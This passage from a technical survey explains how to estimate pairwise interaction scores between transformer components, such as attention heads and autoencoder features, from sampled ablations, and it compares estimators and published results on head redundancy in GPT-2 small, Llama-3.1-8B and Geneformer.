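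The best weights also depend on what the scores are for. Kwon and Zou's *Beta Shapley* (2021) proposed giving more weight to small coalitions of training examples to reduce noise. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) finds that such weights work well for selecting a small part of a dataset, but less well as that part grows. Weights that favour large coalitions didn't fix this. One suggested reason is that a single example hardly affects a model trained on many others, so its marginal contributions to large coalitions may be noisier. Matching the weights to the selection size is therefore not enough if contributions at that size are poorly measured.

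Li and Yu leave finding the best weighting in advance to future work, and the choice of semivalue for data selection is still an open question in the 2026 study. In an ablation study, a researcher could at least avoid picking a winner after the fact by choosing the weights on one half of the prompts and testing them on the other. The criterion for choosing them matters just as much, because selecting for stability alone could favour weights that shrink the interactions along with the noise. The researcher could instead borrow Baniecki and colleagues' test of how well a fitted formula ranks new outputs, using new ablations at the level of damage being studied.

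## Estimating pair scores from a limited number of ablations

Most of the calculations so far assume that a researcher has measured all 2ⁿ coalitions, which takes about a million runs for 20 heads. Studying only one pair doesn't reduce that number, because that pair's score still depends on every coalition. For larger systems, researchers have to sample coalitions, and the choice of weights affects how many runs they need.

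The obvious way to estimate a pair's score is to draw many random contexts, measure the four coalitions in the second difference for each, and average the differences. This is wasteful when there are many pairs. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, so 100 contexts for each pair would take about four million runs.

### One set of runs for every pair

For single scores, Wang and Jia avoid this waste with maximum sample reuse. They draw m coalitions, all equally likely, and estimate the Banzhaf value of component i as

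(mean of v over the runs that keep i) − (mean of v over the runs that ablate i)

Every run falls into one of these two groups for each component, so it contributes to all n scores. Wang and Jia prove that if v lies between 0 and 1, a number of runs proportional to log(n/δ)/ε² is enough to estimate all n scores to within ε with probability 1 − δ. Their guarantee for sampling each component separately requires n times as many runs.

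They also show that no way of drawing coalitions makes this difference of means equal the Shapley value. It does equal the p-weighted Banzhaf value if the researcher keeps each component independently with probability p, because whether i is present then doesn't depend on which other components are present.

The same idea works for pairs. Draw m coalitions at random, multiply each measured value by +4 if the coalition contains both or neither of i and j and by −4 if it contains exactly one, and average:

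estimate of I({i, j}) = (1/m) × Σ ±4 v(S)

This is the Fourier form of the index, computed from a sample instead of from all coalitions. The factor is 4 because each of the four groups (both, only i, only j, neither) makes up a quarter of all coalitions.

### What measurement noise costs

Suppose that each run has an independent error with variance σ². Multiplying by ±4 raises the variance to 16σ², and averaging over m runs gives

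noise variance of a pair score = 16σ²/m

With 1,600 runs, the noise in a pair score has a standard deviation of 0.1σ, regardless of the number of components. But more components mean more pairs, and so more false alarms. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, and if the errors in their scores are roughly normal, about 28 of those errors will exceed three standard deviations.

For other keep probabilities, Marichal and Mathonet's formula replaces ±4 with (x_i − p)(x_j − p)/(p(1−p))², and the noise variance becomes

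σ²/(m p²(1−p)²)

At p = 0.9 the variance is about 123σ²/m, or 7.7 times the Banzhaf figure. Only 1% of the runs ablate both i and j, and the variance of their mean contributes 100σ²/m of that total.

A researcher who cares about only one pair can avoid this penalty by keeping i and j half the time and every other component 90% of the time. The noise variance is then 16σ²/m again. This works for any index with non-negative weights if the researcher draws the context according to those weights, then keeps both i and j, only i, only j or neither with equal probability. Every run gets a factor of ±4, so all such weightings are equally noisy. But the runs then suit only that pair. At p = 0.9, separate designs are less noisy than shared runs for up to seven pairs and noisier for eight or more.

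The weighting therefore matters mainly when the same runs have to serve many pairs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* derives the variance for any index and any way of drawing coalitions. Its formula gives these noise variances for a pair score, in units of σ²/m:

| Index | How the researcher draws coalitions | n = 10 | n = 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | all coalitions equally likely | 16 | 16 |
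| Banzhaf | all sizes equally likely | 31 | 109 |
| Shapley | all sizes equally likely | 36 | 312 |
| Shapley | the best distribution of sizes | 30 | 104 |
| p = 0.9 | each component kept with probability 0.9 | 123 | 123 |

The Shapley index takes many ablations to estimate in large systems because a few coalitions have large weights but are rarely sampled. With 144 heads, sampling every coalition size with equal probability gives the coalition that contains only i and j a multiplier of about 10,000. Sampling very small and very large coalitions more often reduces the noise variance, but it is still more than six times that of the Banzhaf index.

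### What variation in performance costs

Even without measurement noise, a sample of coalitions gives an inexact score, because v differs from coalition to coalition. This sampling variance is often the larger problem. For the Banzhaf index it is

(16 × mean of v² − I({i, j})²) / m

The formula contains the mean of v² rather than the variance of v, so the estimate has errors even when the value function is constant. If performance is always 2, the true score is zero, but the estimate averages +8s and −8s that cancel only approximately.

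Suppose that the logit difference averages 1 over all coalitions, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each measurement has an error of 0.1. For a pair with a small interaction, the sampling variance with m runs is about 20/m and the noise variance is 0.16/m. Reducing the standard deviation of the score to 0.02 would take 400 runs if measurement noise were the only source of error, but the sampling variance raises this to about 50,000.

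Subtracting the average performance from every measurement reduces this to about 10,000. The subtraction doesn't change the true score, since a constant has no interactions. Averaging each of the four groups separately has nearly the same effect. Wang and Jia do this with two groups for single scores.

The same approach works with any function g whose interactions the researcher can calculate exactly. By linearity, the score of v is the score of g plus the score of v − g, and only the second part needs sampling. The closer g is to v, the less variation is left. The next table shows the effect for the backups A and B in the circuit with the gate C, assuming that the circuit sits among many components that do nothing, so that nobody can measure every coalition:

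| Quantity that the researcher averages | Sampling variance × m | Runs for a standard deviation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| v | 5.75 | 2,300 |
| v minus its mean | 3.5 | 1,400 |
| v minus the best linear formula | 0.75 | 300 |
| v minus the best quadratic formula | 0.25 | 100 |

In practice the researcher has to estimate these formulas too, so the savings are smaller. Subtracting a formula also leaves the measurement noise unchanged.

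Measuring a new coalition is usually better than repeating an old one, because new coalitions reduce both the noise variance and the sampling variance. If a researcher measures each sampled coalition r times with the total number of runs fixed, the noise variance stays at 16σ²/m but the sampling variance becomes r times as large.

### Regression and paired coalitions

Kernel Banzhaf, the regression method of Liu and colleagues, removes the linear part of v while it estimates the single scores. Each row of the regression is a coalition, with +1/2 for each component present and −1/2 for each one absent, and the target is that coalition's value of v. With all 2ⁿ coalitions, the coefficients are the Banzhaf values, as they are in the best linear formula. The algorithm samples far fewer coalitions, adds the complement of each, and solves the regression on those rows.

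Liu and colleagues tested it on eight datasets with 20 runs per player, where the players were the input features of a model. They measured the squared error of all the scores relative to the squared size of the true scores:

| Method | Range of median errors across the eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Sampling each player separately | 0.002 to 0.017 |
| Maximum sample reuse | 0.037 to 0.055 |
| Kernel Banzhaf | below 0.0013 |

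Maximum sample reuse did worst despite its better guarantee, and the variance formula explains why. If the players' effects add up, a player's marginal contribution is the same in every context, so sampling it separately gives the exact value after one sample. Sample reuse is still affected by variation from all the other players, and its relative error is (n−1)/m, or just under 0.05 with 20 runs per player. Liu and colleagues measured a similar error, so their value functions were probably close to additive.

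About n log n runs are enough to guarantee a bounded error for Kernel Banzhaf, and the error is proportional to the part of v that a linear formula can't explain.

Kernel Banzhaf gives no pair scores, but its method of pairing each coalition with its complement also works for estimating them. The two runs get the same sign in the pair estimate, because if a coalition contains both or neither of i and j, so does its complement. Adding their values cancels every Fourier term with an odd number of components, including all the single effects. In the gate circuit, this pairing reduces the number of runs needed from 1,400 to 400 without any fitting. The method depends on weighting all coalitions equally. At p = 0.9, the complement of a typical coalition keeps only a tenth of the components, so it has very little weight.

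A regression can also estimate pair scores directly if it includes a product term for every pair. For GPT-2 small, this means 10,441 coefficients, including the constant and the single terms, so ordinary least squares needs at least that many runs. Methods for large systems have to constrain the coefficients or estimate fewer of them.

### SHAP-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ

*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) extends sample reuse to every index that satisfies the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms. It rewrites each index as a sum over all coalitions, where a coalition's multiplier depends only on its size and on how many members of the set of interest it contains. One run can then update every score. The estimates are unbiased, and their variability can be estimated from the same sample.

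Their algorithm subtracts v(∅) from all measurements. For the Banzhaf index, the average performance is a better baseline because subtracting it gives the measurements the smallest possible mean square. The algorithm also measures all the smallest and largest coalitions if the budget allows, and samples from the sizes in between. This suits the Shapley index, but with 144 heads it would waste runs on coalitions that have almost no weight under the Banzhaf index.

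SHAP-IQ was more accurate than an older method that adds the players one at a time in random order, in tests on movie reviews of 14 words and images divided into 14 regions. To estimate Shapley interactions, the older method uses only pairs of players who are next to each other in the order, so each order covers only n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In one comparison, leaving out the sampled middle sizes gave better results than including them, which suggests that the sampling added a lot of variance.

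Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, used regression instead. Their method has two steps for pairs:

1. Fit the Shapley values of single players to the sampled coalitions by weighted least squares, and subtract the fitted formula from v.
2. Fit the pair scores to what remains. The formula for a coalition is minus half the sum of the scores of all pairs that have exactly one member in it.

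The weights in the second step are 1/C(n−4, t−2) for coalitions of size t, and a very large number for coalitions with fewer than two players present or fewer than two absent. The paper proves that this procedure gives the exact Shapley interaction indices for pairs when it uses all coalitions. For larger sets, the paper has a conjecture that agrees with numerical tests.

KernelSHAP-IQ clearly beat the sampling methods on two regression tasks with 8 and 12 features. On the 14-word reviews, it did about as well for pairs as SVARM-IQ, which reduces variance by averaging coalitions of different sizes separately. KernelSHAP-IQ's main weakness is the number of coefficients it has to fit, and errors in its first step carry over to the second.

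### Searching for a few large coefficients

SPEX, Kang and colleagues' method, relies on the observation that a few Fourier coefficients often explain most of a model's behaviour. It finds the large coefficients without listing all the candidate sets.

The algorithm starts with 256 coalitions, chosen so that a transform of their values has 256 entries, or bins. Each bin contains the sum of many of the original coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them. To find which set a large coefficient belongs to, the algorithm measures the coalitions again after switching every component in a chosen group between kept and ablated. The value in the bin changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the set's members, so each repetition gives one bit of information about the set.

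The groups come from an error-correcting code, so the algorithm can identify the set even if noise makes a few answers wrong. It then subtracts that set's coefficient from the other bins where it appears, which leaves more bins with a single large coefficient, and repeats the search.

The method needs roughly C × 2^b × t × log n runs for n inputs. Kang and colleagues use C = 3 separate arrangements of coalitions, b = 8, and t = 5, where t is also roughly the largest set size the search can handle. For 100 inputs, this comes to about 20,000 runs. The method scales to about 1,000 inputs, and on long texts it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input alone. An earlier algorithm that searched for large dividends instead of large Fourier coefficients failed in practice because the dividends amplify noise.

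### Fitting trees to sampled coalitions

ProxySPEX replaces the coded coalitions with random ones and lets decision trees find the interactions. Butler and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Draw coalitions uniformly at random and measure v for each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, to predict v from the list of components present.
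3. Extract the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the paper's tests.
4. Refit these coefficients to the measurements by regression, if this improves predictions on held-out data.

A pair's Banzhaf score is then 4 times its coefficient. On sentiment classification and image captioning, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs in their tests. For 144 components, that would be about 2,100 to 8,300 runs, fewer than the number of coefficients in a full quadratic formula. They also applied the method to attention heads.

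The saving depends on the assumption that important interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a set with a large coefficient usually has subsets with large coefficients. To check this, the researchers took the sets with the largest coefficients in 20 examples and removed one member at a time from each. More than 80% of the smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. The examples came from sentiment classification and image captioning, so they don't show whether model components behave the same way.

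*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* presents ProxySHAP, which computes the interaction scores directly from the trees. Each leaf of a tree has a value c and a path that requires some components to be present and others to be absent. If the path involves d components, including both i and j, the leaf adds c/2^(d−2) to their Banzhaf score when the path requires both to be present or both to be absent, and subtracts it when the path requires one present and the other absent. Leaves whose path lacks i or j contribute nothing.

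For the gate circuit, a tree can test C first, then A, then B. Two leaves have a value of 1:

| Path to the leaf | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C present, A present | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| C present, A absent, B present | −1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| Total | −1/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 |

The totals are the exact Banzhaf scores. Calculating them takes time proportional to the size of the tree, while the number of Fourier coefficients can grow as 4 to the power of the tree's depth. In the paper's tests, the direct method was usually from 2 to more than 10,000 times as fast.

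Across the 54 datasets, ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error. Its version with boosted trees was almost always best for Banzhaf scores of pairs and triples, though replacing the trees with a quadratic regression worked better for pairs on some datasets. For Shapley pair scores, KernelSHAP-IQ could have the lowest error with about 30 features and many runs. Shallow trees worked best with few runs and deeper trees with many. With more than 1,000 features, 2,000 trees of depth three did much better than the software's default of 100 trees of depth six.

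The players in all 54 datasets were parts of a model's input, so the paper doesn't test ablations of model components. In many of the larger tabular tasks, the model under study was a set of boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based method. The paper acknowledges this possible bias and reports that the method's advantage also held for transformers and other models that don't use trees.

### When to correct the trees

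Trees fitted to a sample rarely match v exactly, so their scores contain a systematic error. ProxySHAP can correct this error with an approach that Witter and colleagues developed for single scores. The method applies sample reuse to the residuals, which are the differences between the measured values and the trees' predictions, and adds the result to the trees' scores. The total would be exact if all 2ⁿ coalitions were measured.

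The correction replaces systematic error with random error. If the largest absolute value of v is B and all coalition sizes are equally likely, the paper's bounds on the variance of sample reuse are, up to constant factors:

| Scores | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Single components | B² log n / m | B² √n / m |
| Sets of s components, s ≥ 2 | B² n^(s−1) / m | B² 4^s √n / m |

For the correction, the largest residual replaces B, so better trees also make the correction more precise. But the bounds don't strictly apply, because ProxySHAP fits and corrects the trees using the same runs, where the residuals tend to be smaller than elsewhere. Using separate runs would avoid this problem, but it gave worse results in the tests because each step had less data.

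The paper recommends the correction for systems with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of runs is far larger than n^(k−1), where k is the size of the largest sets. In practice, that meant more than 10,000 runs for medium-sized systems. With 35,000 runs, the correction still helped Shapley pair scores at 90 players but stopped helping Banzhaf pair scores at about 35 players.

To explain this difference, the paper compares the main terms of the two bounds, 16√n and n, and concludes that the Banzhaf correction has the lower variance only above 256 players. But by the paper's exact formulas, the Banzhaf correction already has the lower variance with ten players (31 against 36). Something else must explain the difference, perhaps smaller errors that the trees leave in the Banzhaf scores.

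The advice may also be too pessimistic for a study that needs only Banzhaf scores. The factor √n comes from making all coalition sizes equally likely, and it disappears if all coalitions are equally likely instead. With 144 heads, that change lowers the variance factor from 109 to 16, so the correction could be worthwhile with fewer ablations than the tests suggest.

### Interactions that trees can miss

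If i and j never appear on the same path in any tree, their estimated interaction is exactly zero. This makes the results easy to read, but a zero can mean either that the pair doesn't interact or that the trees didn't capture the interaction.

The risk is greatest for interactions that aren't hierarchical. Suppose two heads write outputs that cancel, so that the model succeeds (v = 1) with both or neither and fails (v = 0) with only one. Their Banzhaf interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, but each head's own Banzhaf value is zero. The algorithm that grows a tree chooses the split that most improves the predictions at that step. Splitting on either head leaves an average performance of 1/2 on both sides, so neither split improves the predictions. The tree can capture the interaction only if the algorithm happens to split on one of the heads for another reason.

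Plain sample reuse does not have this problem. In this example, after the researcher subtracts the average, which is 1/2, every run gives the pair a score of exactly 2.

A researcher can check for missed interactions by holding out some runs when fitting the trees. Applying sample reuse to the residuals in these runs gives an unbiased estimate of the trees' error for every pair. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, each estimate from 2,000 held-out runs has a standard deviation of about 0.009 logits. A missed interaction of 0.05 logits would then stand out even among the 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small.

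## Results on attention heads and other model components

Studies of trained models rarely name an interaction index, but their ablations imply a weighting because they determine which other components are active when the researcher measures a joint effect. Three of the four studies below used attention heads. The fourth, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), ablated internal features of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells.

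| Study | Components | Measured quantity | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | 96 heads in three neighbouring layers | accuracy | all contexts among the 96 heads, equally weighted |
| Gong and colleagues | heads of GPT-2 small | change in output, logit difference | all other heads kept |
| Kendiukhov | eight sets of three features | shifts in later features | all other features kept |
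| Aghilar and colleagues | ten heads of GPT-2 small | logit difference | each pair's two most extreme contexts out of 256 |

### Equal weights over three layers

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, their tree-based method, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied three groups of layers separately (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), so each experiment had 96 heads as players. They measured performance as the model's accuracy on 120 history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and kept another 111 for testing.

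For each group of layers, 5,000 coalitions were drawn with equal probability, and the outputs of the ablated heads were set to zero. Each coalition took about 1.7 seconds, so a group took about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor. Pair scores from a fit to these runs estimate the Banzhaf interaction index for a game whose players are the 96 heads in the group. The other 928 heads stay on in every run.

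The researchers then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep when pruning the model to a given size. They compared it with LASSO, a linear regression that drops weak predictors, and with the best of 5,000 random sets of that size. ProxySPEX gave the highest test accuracy at all three sizes in all three groups of layers. With 111 test questions, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of almost five percentage points. The consistent lead is therefore better evidence than any single gap. The result supports including interactions in the formula. It isn't evidence for equal weights over other weights, because LASSO used the same equally weighted coalitions.

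Butler and colleagues also split the fitted formula's variance into single effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. The share from interactions, especially those within a layer, rose markedly in the later layers. These shares are sums of squared Fourier coefficients, so they don't show whether the heads are synergistic or redundant.

Part of the within-layer share may come from the experimental setup. After ablating heads, the researchers multiplied each layer's remaining output by 32 divided by the number of heads kept. Even if the heads' contributions to performance would otherwise add up, the rescaled layer contributes 32 times the average of the heads kept, and an average is not additive.

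For example, suppose 15 heads from a layer are present, and two more heads from that layer each contribute d more than the average of those 15. Adding either one raises performance by 2d, but the second difference is about −0.24d. Two good heads therefore look slightly redundant, and two poor heads look slightly synergistic. The rescaling alone can't explain the rise in later layers because it affects every layer, but it could contribute if heads in later layers differ more in usefulness.

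### Backups and chains in the intact model

Gong and colleagues looked for heads that become more important once a known group of heads is ablated. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures how much ablating a head changes the model's output, first in the intact model and then with the group already ablated. A head's score is the second change minus the first. If the group is treated as one component, this comparison uses a single context, in which all other heads are kept (p = 1).

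A positive score usually means that the head and the group are redundant in terms of v, because the head contributes more when the group is absent. This doesn't always hold, because the score measures how much the model's whole output changes, whether the change helps or harms performance.

The researchers removed the three name-mover heads of GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads. The ranking scored 0.94 at finding the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating each head alone in the intact model scored 0.60. Removing other groups of three heads, matched for damage and depth, lowered the ranking's score to about 0.40. The method therefore detects a relationship with the name-movers rather than an effect of general damage to the model.

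They also added up each head's separate interactions with the three name-movers, ignoring effects that involve two or three name-movers at once. This version scored 0.93, so higher-order effects seem to matter little for finding these backups, although the test covers only a small part of the model.

Ablating all eleven heads causes a loss of 1.30 logits, which is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven single effects (about 0.7). The excess of about 0.6 combines interaction effects of every order, so it is not the interaction index of any pair. Converting damage to performance reverses the sign of pair effects but not of three-way effects.

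Removing the name-movers one at a time shows how the redundancy depends on context:

| Name-movers already missing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage from ablating one backup | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.083 | 0.102 |

The damage is also the backup's marginal contribution, so each step gives a second difference between a backup and the next name-mover. The three values are −0.013, −0.024 and −0.019. The redundancy is almost twice as large after one name-mover is removed, so measuring it only in the intact model understates it. Some of the difference may arise because the steps involve different name-movers.

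A further test supports the interpretation that the backups compensate. After ablating the name-movers, Gong and colleagues fixed the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model so that they could not respond to the ablation. The logit difference fell by another 0.57.

Kendiukhov found the opposite pattern in Geneformer. The components were features identified by a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into simpler parts. Each set of three had one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11, usually linked to the same biological process. Kendiukhov ablated the features separately and together and measured the effects on features in layer 17.

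Across 5,000 measured effects, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of cases, about equal in 5.8%, and larger in only seven cases. On average, ablating two features together produced 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three related features together produced 59%.

Kendiukhov calls this redundancy and reports almost no synergy. If the effects were losses of performance, the sign convention used here would reverse those labels for pairs. When an early feature feeds a later one in a chain, removing either breaks the path and removing both does little more, so the joint damage is smaller than the sum of the separate damages. In a pure chain, the ratio of joint damage to that sum would be 1/2 for two features and 1/3 for three. Features from three different layers related to the same process could well form partial chains.

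But a shift in a later feature does not necessarily mean worse performance. The ratios also use absolute sizes, so they can fall below 1 without any interaction. If one ablation shifts a feature by +0.6, another shifts it by −0.2, and the two effects add, the joint effect is 0.4, which is half the sum of their absolute sizes, 0.8. The 94.1% is therefore weak evidence of synergy. The scarcity of larger joint effects is more informative, because backups like those in GPT-2 small would produce them. These eight sets of features show little sign of such backups.

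### The objection to half-ablated models

The main objection to equal weights is that the resulting scores describe a badly damaged model. With 96 heads, a random coalition keeps 48 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. Only about two in 5,000 random coalitions keep more than 64. The scores therefore provide little direct evidence about a model that has lost one or two heads.

Butler and colleagues' experiment removes heads only from the first three layers, so a typical run keeps 976 of the model's 1,024 heads, or 95%. But losing half of the heads in those layers may matter more than that percentage suggests, because everything later in the model depends on them. The objection is weakest for pruning, since a pruned model does run without many of its heads, and much stronger for explaining the model's normal behaviour.

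A higher keep probability addresses the objection. At p = 0.9, a coalition would keep about 86 of the 96 heads, with a standard deviation of 3. But the estimate would be noisier. If every pair used the same runs, matching the noise of the Banzhaf estimate would take 7.7 times as many runs, or about 39,000. At Butler and colleagues' speed, those runs would take 18 hours for each group of layers.

Milder ablations also keep the model closer to normal. Gong and colleagues reduced the name-movers' outputs in steps. Ablating a backup caused damage of 0.047 with the name-movers at full strength, 0.076 at half strength and 0.104 at zero. Halving the ablation of the name-movers therefore halved the measured interaction.

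When a researcher weakens both members of a pair, the signal shrinks further. If performance changes linearly with the strength of each head, half-strength ablations reduce each second difference to a quarter of its full-ablation size. Equal weights would then give a quarter of the full-ablation score at p = 0.75, because each of the other heads has an average strength of 0.75. Detecting a signal a quarter as large takes 16 times as many runs if the noise stays the same.

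A milder ablation can also change what the test measures. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) edited single neurons in medical language models. They set each of a neuron's output weights to the average size and kept its sign. This removes the differences in size among the weights but keeps the neuron, so the test measures the value of those differences and can miss the value of having the neuron at all. They edited neurons one at a time, so their results contain no pair scores.

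Another option is to study a small set of heads chosen in advance. Aghilar and colleagues selected ten heads, so an average coalition leaves only five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads ablated. Measuring all 1,024 coalitions on five samples of prompts took them about 21 minutes on one ordinary processor.

The risk is choosing the wrong heads. Single ablations would be a poor basis for the choice because they rank the known backups only slightly better than chance. Aghilar and colleagues chose heads to cover different roles in the name-completion circuit, and included three name-movers but no backups, so the backups stayed on in every run and could take over whenever the name-movers were missing.

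Their extension to 26 heads, including backups, shows how much the selection can matter. Head L8H6 (layer 8, head 6) added 0.467 to the logit difference when the other nine heads in the original selection were ablated, but only 0.017 when the other 25 were ablated. These scores are for a single head, but pair scores depend on the selection for the same reason.

### Can one signed number separate synergy from redundancy?

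Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single signed score per pair can't separate synergy from redundancy. Their main example has three binary inputs, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. All three inputs are needed to determine the output, and knowing only one or two gives no information about it.

When v is the model's output, the Shapley interaction of each pair is +1/4 if the correct output is 1 and −1/4 if it is 0. The Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap interactions are zero for every pair if triples are also scored. The paper doesn't test the Banzhaf index, but with only three interacting players it equals the Shapley index.

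The change of sign comes from the choice of v. Aghilar and colleagues' own scores use the prediction error, which falls by 1/2 when all three inputs are known. If v measures performance as the reduction in this error, every pair has a Banzhaf score of +1/4 whatever the correct output is. The pair scores then correctly indicate synergy, but only the triple's score of +1/2 shows that the third input is necessary.

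The wider criticism still holds, because an average can hide contexts with opposite signs. This is why Aghilar and colleagues report each pair's largest positive and largest negative second difference over all 256 contexts. Neither number is an average with fixed weights, since each pair gets its own two contexts. These are the averages for some of the groups:

| Roles of the two heads | Pairs | Largest positive | Largest negative, as a size |
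|---|---|---|---|
| Both name-movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Both S-inhibition | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |

Duplicate-token and induction heads help detect the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads use this information to make the name-mover heads attend less to that name. The signs of the interactions fit these roles, since the first two types of head can replace each other, while both work together with the S-inhibition heads.

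When one of a pair's two numbers is zero, all indices with non-negative weights give the same sign. For example, the duplicate-token and induction heads look redundant under every such weighting. The name-mover pairs have large values of both signs, so a single signed number can be misleading for them.

The exact sizes need some caution. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs with the same role as mostly redundant, but in the table both groups of such pairs have larger positive values than negative ones. They also report that the positive value exceeds the negative one by at most about 0.193 for any pair, which is inconsistent with the average gap of 0.380 for the four pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads.

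Extreme values have a weakness, because a single rare context can determine them. A pair with a second difference of 0.3 in one context and zero in the other 255 has the same largest positive value as a pair with 0.3 in every context, but their Banzhaf scores are 0.001 and 0.3. Extremes are also more sensitive to noise. If every measurement had an independent error with standard deviation σ, a pair with no interaction would typically show extremes of about +5.7σ and −5.7σ, while the standard deviation of its Banzhaf score would be only 0.125σ. The zeros in the table suggest that independent errors were small in this experiment, where all coalitions used the same prompts.

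Aghilar and colleagues also report that some heads look unimportant in activation patching but have strong joint effects. They compute the patching score by keeping one head and ablating the other nine, which is the context at p = 0. A head with a low score does little alone, but ablating it from the intact model may still have an effect.

None of these experiments compares weightings on the same heads. Butler et al. and Gong et al. each used one weighting, and Aghilar et al. compared indices only on small artificial tasks. But the 1,024 values from the ten-head experiment are enough to calculate the Banzhaf, Shapley and intact-model scores of all 45 pairs without running the model again.

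### Noise from prompts, replacements and metrics

Ablation scores depend on the prompts used. To measure how much, Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with four different samples of 96 prompts. The average rank correlation between samples was 0.91, and the score for finding backups ranged only from 0.934 to 0.945. With only 16 prompts, that score was still 0.931. The eight top-ranked heads were less stable. When two samples were compared, the heads in both top eights made up, on average, 85% of the heads in at least one.

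Averaging over more coalitions doesn't remove this kind of error when all coalitions use the same prompts. The remaining uncertainty depends on how much a pair's score varies between prompts and how many prompts there are. In Aghilar and colleagues' experiment, each sample had 30 prompts, and the averages in the table of roles had standard deviations of up to 0.1 between samples, which is large for averages of 0.2 to 0.4.

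The activations that replace an ablated head had a larger effect on some rankings. Gong and colleagues compared four replacements, again scoring how well each ranking found the backups:

| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Random activation from the data | Random normal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

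The random replacements used one value per head, drawn once and kept the same with and without the name-movers. Drawing a new value for each measurement would have added noise to the difference between the two conditions.

The result also depends on the metric. Gong and colleagues' standard score gives more weight to changes in words that the model considers likely. Without this weighting, the result fell from 0.941 to 0.905. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised it to 0.984. Changing the formula moved the result about seven times as much as changing the prompts.

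Accuracy is a coarse metric because a head can shift the logits without changing any answer. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, each question is worth 0.8 percentage points. Shreyas and colleagues found that margins and accuracy can lead to different conclusions. In two medical models, editing selected neurons slightly raised the margin between the correct answer and its strongest competitor on PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts, which suggests that the neurons' fine structure was harmful there. But replacing the same neurons' activity with its average lowered accuracy by 0.4 points in one model and 3.3 in the other. The two tests used different interventions, so the metric may not be the only cause of the difference.

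Transformers also contain normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream. Removing one head changes this scale and therefore the effects of later heads, even if none of them acts as a backup. Gong and colleagues held the scale at its value in the intact model, which made the backups easier to distinguish from the other heads and raised the score for finding them from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads went from about zero to negative.

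The choices of replacement, metric and normalization change the value function itself, so a researcher can only repeat the analysis under several reasonable choices and check which pairs' interactions keep the same sign and rank.

When a researcher samples coalitions, differences between contexts add another source of error. Aghilar and colleagues found that measuring all four terms of a second difference in the same context, rather than drawing a separate context for each term, reduced the variance by a factor of 886 for the median pair. Sample reuse doesn't match contexts, but it lets all 45 pairs of the ten heads share the same runs. Even if the runs were divided among the pairs, matched contexts would have about a twentieth of the variance of sample reuse. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs, so sample reuse would have the lower variance there unless matching helped far more than it did for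 these ten heads.
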